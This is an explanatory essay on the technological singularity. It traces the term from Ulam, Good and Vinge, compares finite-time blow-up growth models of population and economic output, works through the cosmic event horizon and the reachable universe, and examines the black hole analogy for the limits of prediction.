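# The technological singularity as cosmic event or metaphor, and what a spread into space would involve

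## The word "singularity" and the three questions it raises

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when greater-than-human intelligence changes technology and society beyond the reach of earlier models. Most people who use the term have machine intelligence in mind. The word was already used in mathematics for a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for instance by growing without bound. In physics, it means a place where spacetime, as described by Einstein's general relativity, ends and the theory no longer makes predictions. Some of those who applied the word to technology also expect machines to spread from Earth into the galaxy and beyond, so it is easy to interpret an event in computing as an event in cosmology.

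### Where the word came from

Discussions of the word "singularity" usually start with Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before.

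Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words. He does not say which of the two men came up with "singularity", and he does not mention intelligent machines, so the sentence is weak evidence for the common practice of crediting von Neumann with the idea. "Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics (a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value), and both men would have known it. But Ulam names no function or quantity, so he seems to have meant the term as a metaphor.

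The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the concept from this paper, although the word "singularity" was already in print and Good did not use it to name the process.

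What Good described is now usually called superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term as the title of a book, which the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced with a looser definition, machine brains that surpass general human intelligence. Superintelligence is distinct from an intelligence explosion, which is a process, and either could occur without the other. Engineers might build a superintelligence through decades of ordinary work without runaway improvement, or runaway improvement might start but stall well short of superintelligence.

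The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word as a name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways such intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our old models must be discarded". He also quoted Ulam's sentence but disagreed with it, because von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, while Vinge considered superhuman intellect the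 essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

Twelve years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) explained his choice of word. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite. The word also drew on physics, where the familiar picture is a black hole, for the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He jokingly gave a third reason, that the singularity was "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

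By then the word had several meanings. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* gives a sorting by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, into three schools:

- Accelerating change, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil represents: information technology improves exponentially, and one can project the curves forward. Kurzweil arrives at 2045.
- The event horizon, which is Vinge's: after smarter-than-human minds exist, people can no longer foresee what technology will do.
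- The intelligence explosion, which is Good's: an intelligence improves itself, and so gets better at improving itself.

These ideas are hard to reconcile. Anyone who extends a curve to 2045 to work out what engineers will be able to build then assumes that the future is predictable, but Vinge made unpredictability central to the singularity.

### Three separate questions

The word "singularity" has many meanings. A person who talks about a cosmic singularity is making three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

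*Is the word literally true of anything?* Some measurable quantity, such as economic output or computing power, may actually approach infinity at a definite date. There may be a boundary past which prediction fails as completely as sight fails at the edge of a black hole. Or the word may only be a vivid way of saying "big change". Answering this question requires studying growth curves and the limits of forecasting, but not space.

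*Would the event lead to expansion beyond Earth?* The evidence here concerns what very capable machines would try to do (or what people would have them do), how much energy and material expansion would take, and whether anyone could keep control over the distances involved.

*Would that expansion matter on the scale of the universe?* This depends on how far a craft can ever travel, how much of the universe lies within that distance, and what one counts as mattering.

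A passage in Vinge's essay shows how easily a claim about prediction can be mistaken for one about space. He says that science-fiction writers could once set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, and that a galactic empire seemed like something only beings beyond humanity would run. Now even interplanetary empires looked that way. His point concerns how soon writers become unable to predict the future, and it gives no reason to think that anybody will build an empire.

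These questions can have different answers. Suppose that machine intelligence improves slowly for the next thousand years, along a curve that forecasters correctly predict. No quantity becomes infinite, and nobody can point to the day on which machines overtook people. There has then been no "singularity" in any of the senses above, yet the civilization could still go on to send out craft that settle one galaxy after another. Whether machine intelligence develops quickly or slowly makes almost no difference to how many galaxies it could fill. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the region open to a civilization starting from Earth loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. A delay of a thousand years would therefore shrink the region by about one part in 5 million, and a delay of a million years by about 0.02%.

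In the opposite case, a singularity makes every old model of human affairs useless but never spreads into space. In his 2005 talk Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Even if a hard takeoff surprised everyone, no effect of it could have reached another star by the time it ended, because in 100 hours light covers less than a three-hundredth of the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. Perhaps nothing but stray radio signals would ever reach one. The new intelligence might have work to do only on Earth, it might need no resources from elsewhere, or people might manage to confine it.

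Intermediate cases are also possible. A civilization might settle the whole Milky Way and stop there. That would be an enormous expansion by human standards, but it would cover only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as within reach.

The three questions are independent, except that if nothing leaves Earth, there is no expansion whose importance could be in question. Answering yes to the question about expansion still leaves the other two open.

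### The universe around such an expansion

Nothing can travel through space faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A light-year, the distance light covers in a year, is therefore the farthest that any craft, signal or other influence can travel in that time. In a universe of fixed size, this limit would only cause delay, since a traveller could reach any place given enough time.

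The universe is expanding. Astronomers discovered this in the 1920s, when they found that most galaxies are receding from ours and that the more distant ones recede faster. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, writes the rule as v = HD, where v is the speed of recession, H is the expansion rate and D is the distance. H is today about 70 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light-years, so a galaxy 326 million light-years away recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second. Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. Every mark moves away from every other, and no mark is the centre. Planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies keep their size because forces hold them together. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, so those will stay within reach.

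By Ord's figures, the rule gives a recession speed equal to that of light at about 14.4 billion light-years, and a higher speed beyond that. This breaks no physical law, because the distance grows through the expansion of space, not through the galaxies moving through space at that speed. Light sent from Earth can still reach some of these galaxies. The space behind the light expands too, so its distance from Earth also comes to grow by more than a light-year per year, and in some cases it catches up with the galaxy.

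The accelerating expansion of the universe, which two teams of astronomers discovered in the late 1990s, puts galaxies out of reach. The unknown cause of the acceleration is called dark energy, and it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. In the standard model of cosmology, its density stays constant while matter thins out as space grows, so dark energy increasingly controls the expansion. The growth of space approaches an exponential, in which distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity double every 12 billion years, by Ord's figures.

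Cosmologists work out how far a traveller can get in an expanding universe by using comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with space. Galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions on the grid, and one grid light-year equals one ordinary light-year today. When space has doubled in size, each grid light-year will be two ordinary light-years long, and light will need two years to cross it. If a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size now, and c is the speed of light, then light crosses the grid at a speed of c/a(t).

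Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that space were already doubling every 12 billion years. In the first 12 billion years, a light ray would cross about 8.7 billion light-years of grid. In the next 12 billion, it would cross half as much, about 4.3 billion, and the distance would keep halving every 12 billion years after that. The total would approach about 17.3 billion light-years but never exceed it. The expansion rate today is somewhat higher than the rate it will settle at, so the true total is a little smaller, and Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years.

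This distance is the cosmic event horizon. A signal that leaves Earth now will never reach anything beyond it. The region inside it is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe, and it contains everything that a craft leaving now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. Astronomers can mark the boundary by redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. Davis and Ord both put the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, where wavelengths have grown to 2.8 times their original length. *A Map of the Universe* gives 1.69, which would put it slightly closer.

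Telescopes show galaxies well past that line. The observable universe is everything from which light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. It extends 46.4 billion light-years from Earth because the regions that sent the oldest light have moved farther away since then. Astronomers can see a distant galaxy by light that left it long ago, but a craft sent there now would also have to cross the space that expansion adds during the trip.

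| | Observable universe | Reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Everything whose light has had time to reach Earth | Everything a craft leaving now could ever get to |
| Radius today (comoving) | 46.4 billion light-years | 16.5 billion light-years |
| Galaxies, on Ord's estimate | About 400 billion | About 20 billion |
| Change over time | Grows | Shrinks |

So less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe could ever be affected by anything from Earth. The number is falling slowly, by about three galaxies a year. Ord estimates that a civilization that waited a billion years would lose about 20% of what it could reach today, and that after some 150 billion years it could reach only the Local Group. Cosmologists generally think that similar galaxies continue far beyond what anyone can see, perhaps without end. An expansion from Earth that "filled the universe"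 could therefore fill at most this one sphere.

These distances all assume that dark energy stays constant, which is less certain than it was a few years ago. Davis reports hints from measurements of exploding stars and of how galaxies cluster that dark energy may vary over time, but she leaves open whether the hints are real or come from errors in the data. The outcome depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate, and Ord expects roughly similar results, with only a finite number of galaxies in reach. Davis gives a stricter condition, that a horizon requires expansion that becomes at least exponential, but the sum over the grid is also finite for many slower kinds of acceleration. If w stayed below −1, the horizon would eventually shrink to nothing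 and tear all structures apart, which Davis considers unlikely on theoretical grounds. If w stayed above −1/3, the acceleration would stop and the sum would grow without limit. *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion* (2019) states that there is no cosmic event horizon when the total is infinite. A signal from Earth could then reach any galaxy, given enough time.

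## Growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

In the literal mathematical sense, a technological singularity would be a date on which some quantity becomes infinite. Whether a quantity can do this depends on how its growth rate changes with its size.

In exponential growth the rate stays the same at every size. If x is the quantity, t is time and k is the rate, then

dx/dt = kx

so x grows each year by a fixed share of whatever it already is. At 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years, forever. The numbers become enormous, but on any date one cares to name, x is finite.

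Now let the rate rise with size:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here e is a positive number that sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. (It has nothing to do with the constant 2.718.) The growth rate is now k·x^e, and setting e to zero gives back the exponential. To solve the equation, put everything containing x on one side and integrate from the starting value x0:

1/x^e = 1/x0^e − e·k·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at

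t = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

When 1/x^e is zero, x is infinite. Mathematicians say that the solution "blows up", and the date is a finite-time singularity.

Suppose x starts at 1, k is 0.02 a year and e is 1. At first x grows at 2% a year, like an exponential with the same k, and it reaches 2 at year 25. By then it is growing at 4% a year, so it reaches 4 only 12.5 years later, at year 37.5, and 8 at year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on adds up to 50, so x doubles infinitely many times before year 50. The exponential has reached 2.7 by then.

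Weaker feedback only postpones the date. With e at 0.1, the curve reaches infinity in year 500. Any positive e produces a singularity, so a small error in measuring e can make a curve that has none appear to reach one on a definite date.

### A date for infinite population

The best-known date of this kind is about five weeks away. It comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a blow-up curve to world population. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their reasoning was about communication. Crowding slows the growth of most species because the animals compete for food and space. But people can talk to each other and form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster.

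They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. This is the blow-up equation with e very close to 1. The year 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, which is a Friday, and the choice of day was presumably a joke. The fit was serious. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that Napoleon, with the data of his time, could have predicted it to within 30 years.

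| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For three decades the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 the systems theorist Umpleby titled an article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says growth began to fall behind around 1993. The two accounts roughly agree, since the curves crossed at about that time, and they then separated quickly. Moving the infinity to 2032, the latest date within the stated margin, does not fix the formula, which would still give about 20 billion people for 2023.

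The fit failed because the growth rate stopped rising. In the formula, the rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1% in about 1968 and has since halved. It could never have followed the curve to the end, because the formula's rate passes 25% by 2023. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so population would grow by only about 25% a year even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died.

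The acceleration ended because births fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had argued that technology would keep people fed, so their descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and they wanted the birth rate cut to about half. IBTimes UK reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though no worldwide authority imposed the change. For most of history, more food meant more people. In the last century or so this reversed across most of the world, and women had fewer children as living standards rose. A bigger and richer population then no longer grew faster, so the equation lost its justification.

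The formula also goes wrong when run backwards, giving a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the Big Bang. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, dates the start of the blow-up pattern to about 1700 and extrapolates it to infinity in 2030. So a curve can fit about three centuries of data well and still be useless for predicting the next decade.

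### Infinite economic output

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) later applied the same equation to different data, using population from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output, and stock-market indices. In their model, technology advances as the population grows, and the Earth can support more people as technology advances. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

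That date is less certain than its margin of error suggests. A simple fit to population gave 2078, and one to the Dow Jones index gave 2068. The researchers arrived at 2052 after adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and they conceded that an extra adjustable quantity was bound to improve the fit. They called an infinite population clearly impossible on a finite Earth, and wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Population growth had already peaked some 80 years before their date, which they took as a sign that the transition had begun.

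The most careful work of this kind is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It studies gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, the bare cost of subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so for most of its length the series mainly tracks population.

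Roodman added randomness, so that plagues and lucky inventions could push history off the curve, and simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69. That probability depends on the equation being right, which is in doubt, so it is almost no guide to the actual future.

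He also tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, but output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Fast and slow periods seem to last longer than the model predicts. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thinks correcting for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

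Growth would also have to rise drastically and soon to stay on the curve, which puts output at $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with under 4% between 2000 and 2019. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still gets a median of 2047, but he contrasts this with the reasonable expectation, given current conditions, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

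Ordinary economic theory can produce the same behaviour, so all this is more than curve-fitting. Roodman gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The economy starts with one unit of each and one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, because this amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to 4. If each input then grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, output rises to 36. The growth rate rises because output can buy better technology, and one discovery can serve every factory at once.

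The loop depends on labour growing too. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that new ideas get harder to find, so in the most plausible models even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate if more output leads to more people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses falling birth rates to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, after millennia of acceleration. If machines could do people's work, and higher output led to more machines, this feedback might return. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion, but that depends on what machines will be able to do, which can't be determined by fitting a model to the history of farming and industry.

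### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) searched American economic statistics for signs of explosive growth instead of extending a long-run curve. He divides the inputs to production into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else. Information gets cheaper very fast, but he points out that the economy also depends on the other inputs.

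The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch to an input as it becomes relatively cheaper. If it is above 1, information, the fast-improving input, comes to dominate spending, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop mattering. In one simulation, Nordhaus held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25, and growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

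Late in Nordhaus's simplified model, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Output then rises far faster than an ordinary exponential, but it is still finite on every date, so even this growth is not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus therefore had to choose a threshold, and he dates the singularity to when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found |
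|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No; growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but the threshold is not due until about 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but the threshold is over 100 years away |
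| Unmeasured gains showing up in industries outside computing | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. His negative results are good evidence that explosive growth was not under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about the future, because most of the data stop around 2014, before the current generation of AI existed. The two dates are even less reliable. He got the first by extending in a straight line a recent rise in capital's share of about half a percentage point a year, but a straight line is a poor guide to a process that would be defined by acceleration.

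### Exponential trends in computing

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a different type of curve. He relies on the falling cost of computing, which by Nordhaus's figures dropped by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This trend is exponential, so if it continued to 2045 or even 2145, the cost would be very low but not zero, and any sum of money would still buy a finite amount of computing.

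The point where an exponential curve seems to become vertical on ordinary graph paper depends on the scale. Plotted over 500 years, 2% annual growth looks flat and then shoots up near the end. Plotted over 1,000 years, the same curve looks flat at year 500 and shoots up near year 1,000. No point on the curve is special, because the quantity always takes the same time to double.

To get a date from an exponential curve, a forecaster has to choose a level for it to cross, perhaps the computing power of one human brain or of all human brains together. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, choosing a level a thousand times higher makes the date about ten years later. Crossing the level may have large consequences, but they would have to come from what the machines can do at that point, since the curve itself continues as before.

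### Resistance, delay and limited resources

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, raised a general objection to Vinge's idea in 1998. He wrote that any singularity can be made non-singular "by a simple resistive term", and that the real world always has one. Nothing works perfectly, machines break, and power supplies fail.

This is nearly right, but it matters how the resistance grows. In the earlier example, dx/dt = 0.02x², subtracting a loss of 0.01x, as if 1% of the machines wore out each year, halves the initial growth rate. But x still becomes infinite, at about year 69 rather than year 50, because the growth is proportional to x² and the loss only to x. The resistance has to grow faster than the growth term to remove the infinity.

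A limited resource has this effect. Suppose that growth slows in proportion to how much of the resource is in use, and that the supply runs out at x = 100:

dx/dt = 0.02x²·(1 − x/100)

At year 25 the limited curve is at 1.97 and the unlimited curve is at 2. At year 43.75 they are at 6.9 and 8. By year 50, when the unlimited curve becomes infinite, the limited curve has reached 28, and it levels off just below 100 a few years later. The blow-up equation would fit ordinary noisy data from the first 40 years very well, so an excellent fit to past data is no evidence that the ceiling is missing.

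Delay also prevents an infinity. The equations assume that every gain feeds back at once, in infinitely many tiny steps, but Roodman points out that real inventions take time to spread. In his example with four inputs, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764 over three rounds. If each round takes a generation, output becomes very large but remains finite after any number of generations.

Roodman also ran a version with natural resources that the economy uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. The economy took off as before, exhausted the resources and collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people may change their behaviour as a shortage approaches. The model still shows that an equation can match past acceleration without predicting endless growth.

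Nordhaus doubts that physical limits must stop growth from accelerating, because technology can reduce the material and energy needed for each unit of output. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, and he estimates that the energy needed for computation has since fallen by a factor of ten trillion. This is a strong argument against the view that the limit must be close. It cannot make infinite output possible, though, because the energy per unit would have to fall to zero by a fixed date.

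Expanding into space would not sustain such growth either. A civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light can reach a volume that grows at most with the cube of time, and even exponential growth eventually outpaces that. The reachable universe is also finite, though extremely large.

### Losing regularity without becoming infinite

In his 2005 talk, Vinge used "singularity" in a looser sense, to mean a loss of regularity. This sense is mathematically correct and avoids most of these difficulties. A graph that falls to zero in a straight line and then rises in a straight line has a singularity at the corner, where its slope jumps, although all its values are finite. Johansen and Sornette describe a subtler case, a growth equation in which the population stays finite at the critical date while its growth rate becomes infinite. Vinge cited their paper in the talk as an approach to near-future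 "strangeness" from a very different direction.

The weaker definition makes the claim possible but much less special. Roodman's three high results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern of growth, and the peak in population growth around 1968 ended an acceleration that had lasted for centuries. Both were losses of regularity in the loose sense, but neither was a mathematical singularity even by Vinge's standard, because growth rates changed over decades, with no corner or jump. A takeoff that lasted 100 hours might look like a corner on a graph of world history, but it would presumably be a smooth curve on an hourly graph.

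If an equation fitted to past growth has output or population becoming infinite in 2047, it must stop being accurate before then, because neither can be infinite. This does not mean that anything dramatic will happen that year, or that growth will end in an explosion rather than a collapse or a gentle slowdown. The equation may also fail long before that date. Von Foerster's formula had to fail by November 2026, but it went wrong in the early 1990s, when population growth fell behind the curve because people were having smaller families.

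## The black hole comparison and the limits of prediction

Vinge took the word "singularity" from both physics and mathematics, and the black hole comparison appeared in print first. He began using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In a passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

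### What a black hole is

A rocket has to reach about 11 kilometres per second to escape from the Earth's surface. If something squeezed the Earth into a smaller ball, the escape speed at the new surface would be higher. For a mass M, it reaches the speed of light, c, at the radius

r = 2GM/c²

where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. This radius is about 3 kilometres for the Sun and 9 millimetres for the Earth. When a mass lies entirely within its own radius, light from inside can't get out, and the boundary is an event horizon. (Rotating black holes need a more complicated formula.)

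The horizon has no material surface. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about 4 million times the Sun's mass, so its horizon is about 12 million kilometres from the centre. A person falling through it feet first would feel a difference in pull between head and feet of about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, and would notice nothing. Someone watching from far away would never see the crossing. Light from the falling person would arrive later and redder until the image appeared to freeze and faded from view.

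The gravitational singularity is further in. Inside the horizon, falling inward is as unavoidable as moving into the future, and in this black hole the person would reach the singularity within about a minute. There, in the simplest solution of Einstein's equations, the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. The person's path through spacetime ends, and the equations do not predict what comes next. Most physicists think this means that general relativity fails there, and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will replace it.

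### Failed laws and blocked signals

Comparisons with a black hole tend to conflate the singularity with the event horizon. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity. A few paragraphs later, Brand puts the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". Hawking's remark applies only to the singularity. A horizon blocks signals, but it does not prevent prediction. Physicists can calculate that the falling person has about a minute left, although nobody outside could ever check. If every singularity has a horizon around it, as the physicist Roger Penrose conjectured, then horizons also keep the theory's failure inside from affecting predictions about the world outside.

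Vinge described the singularity both as a point where known laws fail and as a limit on what people can foresee. In his 1983 article, he compared it to the centre of a black hole, where the laws of physics fail. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people must discard their old models, which also suggests failed laws, but he also described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", which suggests a limit on foresight. By 2005 his explanation of the word "singularity" included both ideas. Science 2.0 distinguishes the "infinite" singularity from the "horizon singularity", a threshold after which further development becomes harder to predict than the future usually is.

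In Vinge's account, the rules that would fail are human rules rather than laws of nature. In the original version of his 1993 essay, he wrote that the change would throw away all the previous rules "from the human point of view". The magazine version drops that phrase and uses "the human rules". He seems to have meant the rules of thumb by which people understand economies, wars and one another. Physics could still describe the matter in a machine cleverer than any human, but it cannot describe what happens at a gravitational singularity, so in this respect the comparison is only a metaphor.

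### Where forecasts stop

The horizon part of the comparison is more promising, since there is a limit to how far ahead forecasters can see. A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given observer's models of the future stop being useful.

Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every d days. If it starts at e₀ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

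T = d·log₂(E/e₀)

If errors double every two days and start at 1% of the useless level, the forecast horizon T is about 13 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely adds less than a week. The forecast worsens gradually, with no sudden failure on day 13. It is already poor on day 11, and someone with looser standards could still use it on day 15. If a forecaster measures everything again tomorrow, the horizon moves one day later, much as the horizon at sea recedes as one approaches it.

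The same arithmetic would limit a superintelligence's forecasts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence, who wrote in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates until things are "too misty to compute". Lawrence and another sceptic, Anderson, treat this as a limit on intelligence itself. In the example above, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days. A far more capable mind might therefore predict such systems further ahead than people can, but perhaps not much further.

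Vinge's wall would have to stay at a fixed date, unlike the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship approaches. If the wall stood at 2030, the latest date in his 1993 forecast, people who could see 37 years ahead in 1993 could see only four years ahead in 2026, losing a year of foresight every year. This could happen if change sped up enough, because the amount of change people can follow would take fewer and fewer years. The limit of prediction might then stay at one date or even move to an earlier one. But the date would still depend on who was predicting and what they wanted to know. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, for example, and those predictions would fail only if a civilization moved the Moon or the Earth.

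| | Gravitational singularity | Event horizon of a black hole | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops there | The theory | Signals to the outside | The usefulness of a forecast |
| Is it sharp? | Yes, in general relativity | Yes, though a traveller may not notice it | No |
| Is it one-way? | Paths end there | Things can go in but not out | People pass it by waiting |
| Is it the same for all observers? | Yes | Yes, for all who stay outside for good | No |

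A black hole's event horizon is the same for all distant observers, unlike the cosmic event horizon, which is centred on each observer's own galaxy. It also does not retreat as a traveller approaches. Its exact position depends on everything that will ever fall into the hole, so a traveller could not find it with any instrument carried along. The tidal pull that stretches the falling traveller like taffy in Brand's description is negligible at the edge of a very large black hole.

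The one-way part of the comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody can observe the future directly, with or without superintelligence, and everyone who survives until a given date sees what happens then. An observer can stay outside a black hole permanently, but nobody can avoid moving forward in time.

One could fix this by putting the boundary between people instead of between dates. In Brand's account, some people keep up with technology and disappear from view, while others fall behind and can no longer understand it. Those left behind might find the world permanently baffling, but they could still ask questions, watch what the others built and object to it, none of which is possible across an event horizon.

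### The 1998 symposium

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected about a dozen comments on Vinge's idea. Several contributors thought Vinge's readers were arguing about different things under one name.

Bostrom separated three claims about the singularity: that technological development becomes extremely fast (verticality), that minds greater than human ones appear (superintelligence), and that nobody can know what comes afterwards (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence came quickly but people had foreseen the results, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand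 each other.

Bostrom thought unpredictability was the doubtful claim, and a very strong one, since it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had". Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which actions would help. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives a partial answer, that people can expect profound change without knowing what the change will be. This is enough to justify worry but gives no guidance about what to do, so Bostrom's objection to the strong claim stands.

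Anders Sandberg, who worked on ideas about enhancing humans, had already sorted the versions differently, and the writer Damien Broderick reported his scheme to the symposium. In the transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. The inflexion point is where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, halfway up an S-shaped curve. The prediction horizon is the date after which things become too strange to follow. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous version because discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

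Yudkowsky's three schools, which came later, match Bostrom's claims quite closely:

| Idea | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Nearest of Sandberg's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology speeds up | Verticality | Accelerating change | Inflexion point, where the speeding up ends |
| Minds surpass human ones | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Transcension |
| Forecasts fail | Unpredictability | Event horizon | Prediction horizon |

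The match is not exact, because Kurzweil's exponential growth is much less extreme than verticality, and Good's explosion is a route to superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself. In a later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings but found the same three main groups, which he credited Bostrom with noticing first. He also complained that the word had led some critics to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

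Yudkowsky's contribution to the symposium was the most extreme. He wrote that ordinary assumptions about life rest on principles that come from evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory of mortal beings, and that these principles would not survive. Yet he also stated as fact that a singularity happens to every intelligent species that does not die out first, and that it is rapid and complete. He could hardly have known this if all the principles people use to form expectations were about to fail. He has since called everything he wrote before 2003 obsolete.

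Hanson saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". He thought vision fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, and that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. He doubted that Vinge himself believed in such a horizon, because Vinge had used present-day ideas about minds to work out how strange the new ones could be, and plainly enjoyed thinking about what would follow. Hanson asked him to give up the word "unknowable", because it had become a mental block for many able people and some of Vinge's admirers were rebuking anyone who tried to analyse the matter.

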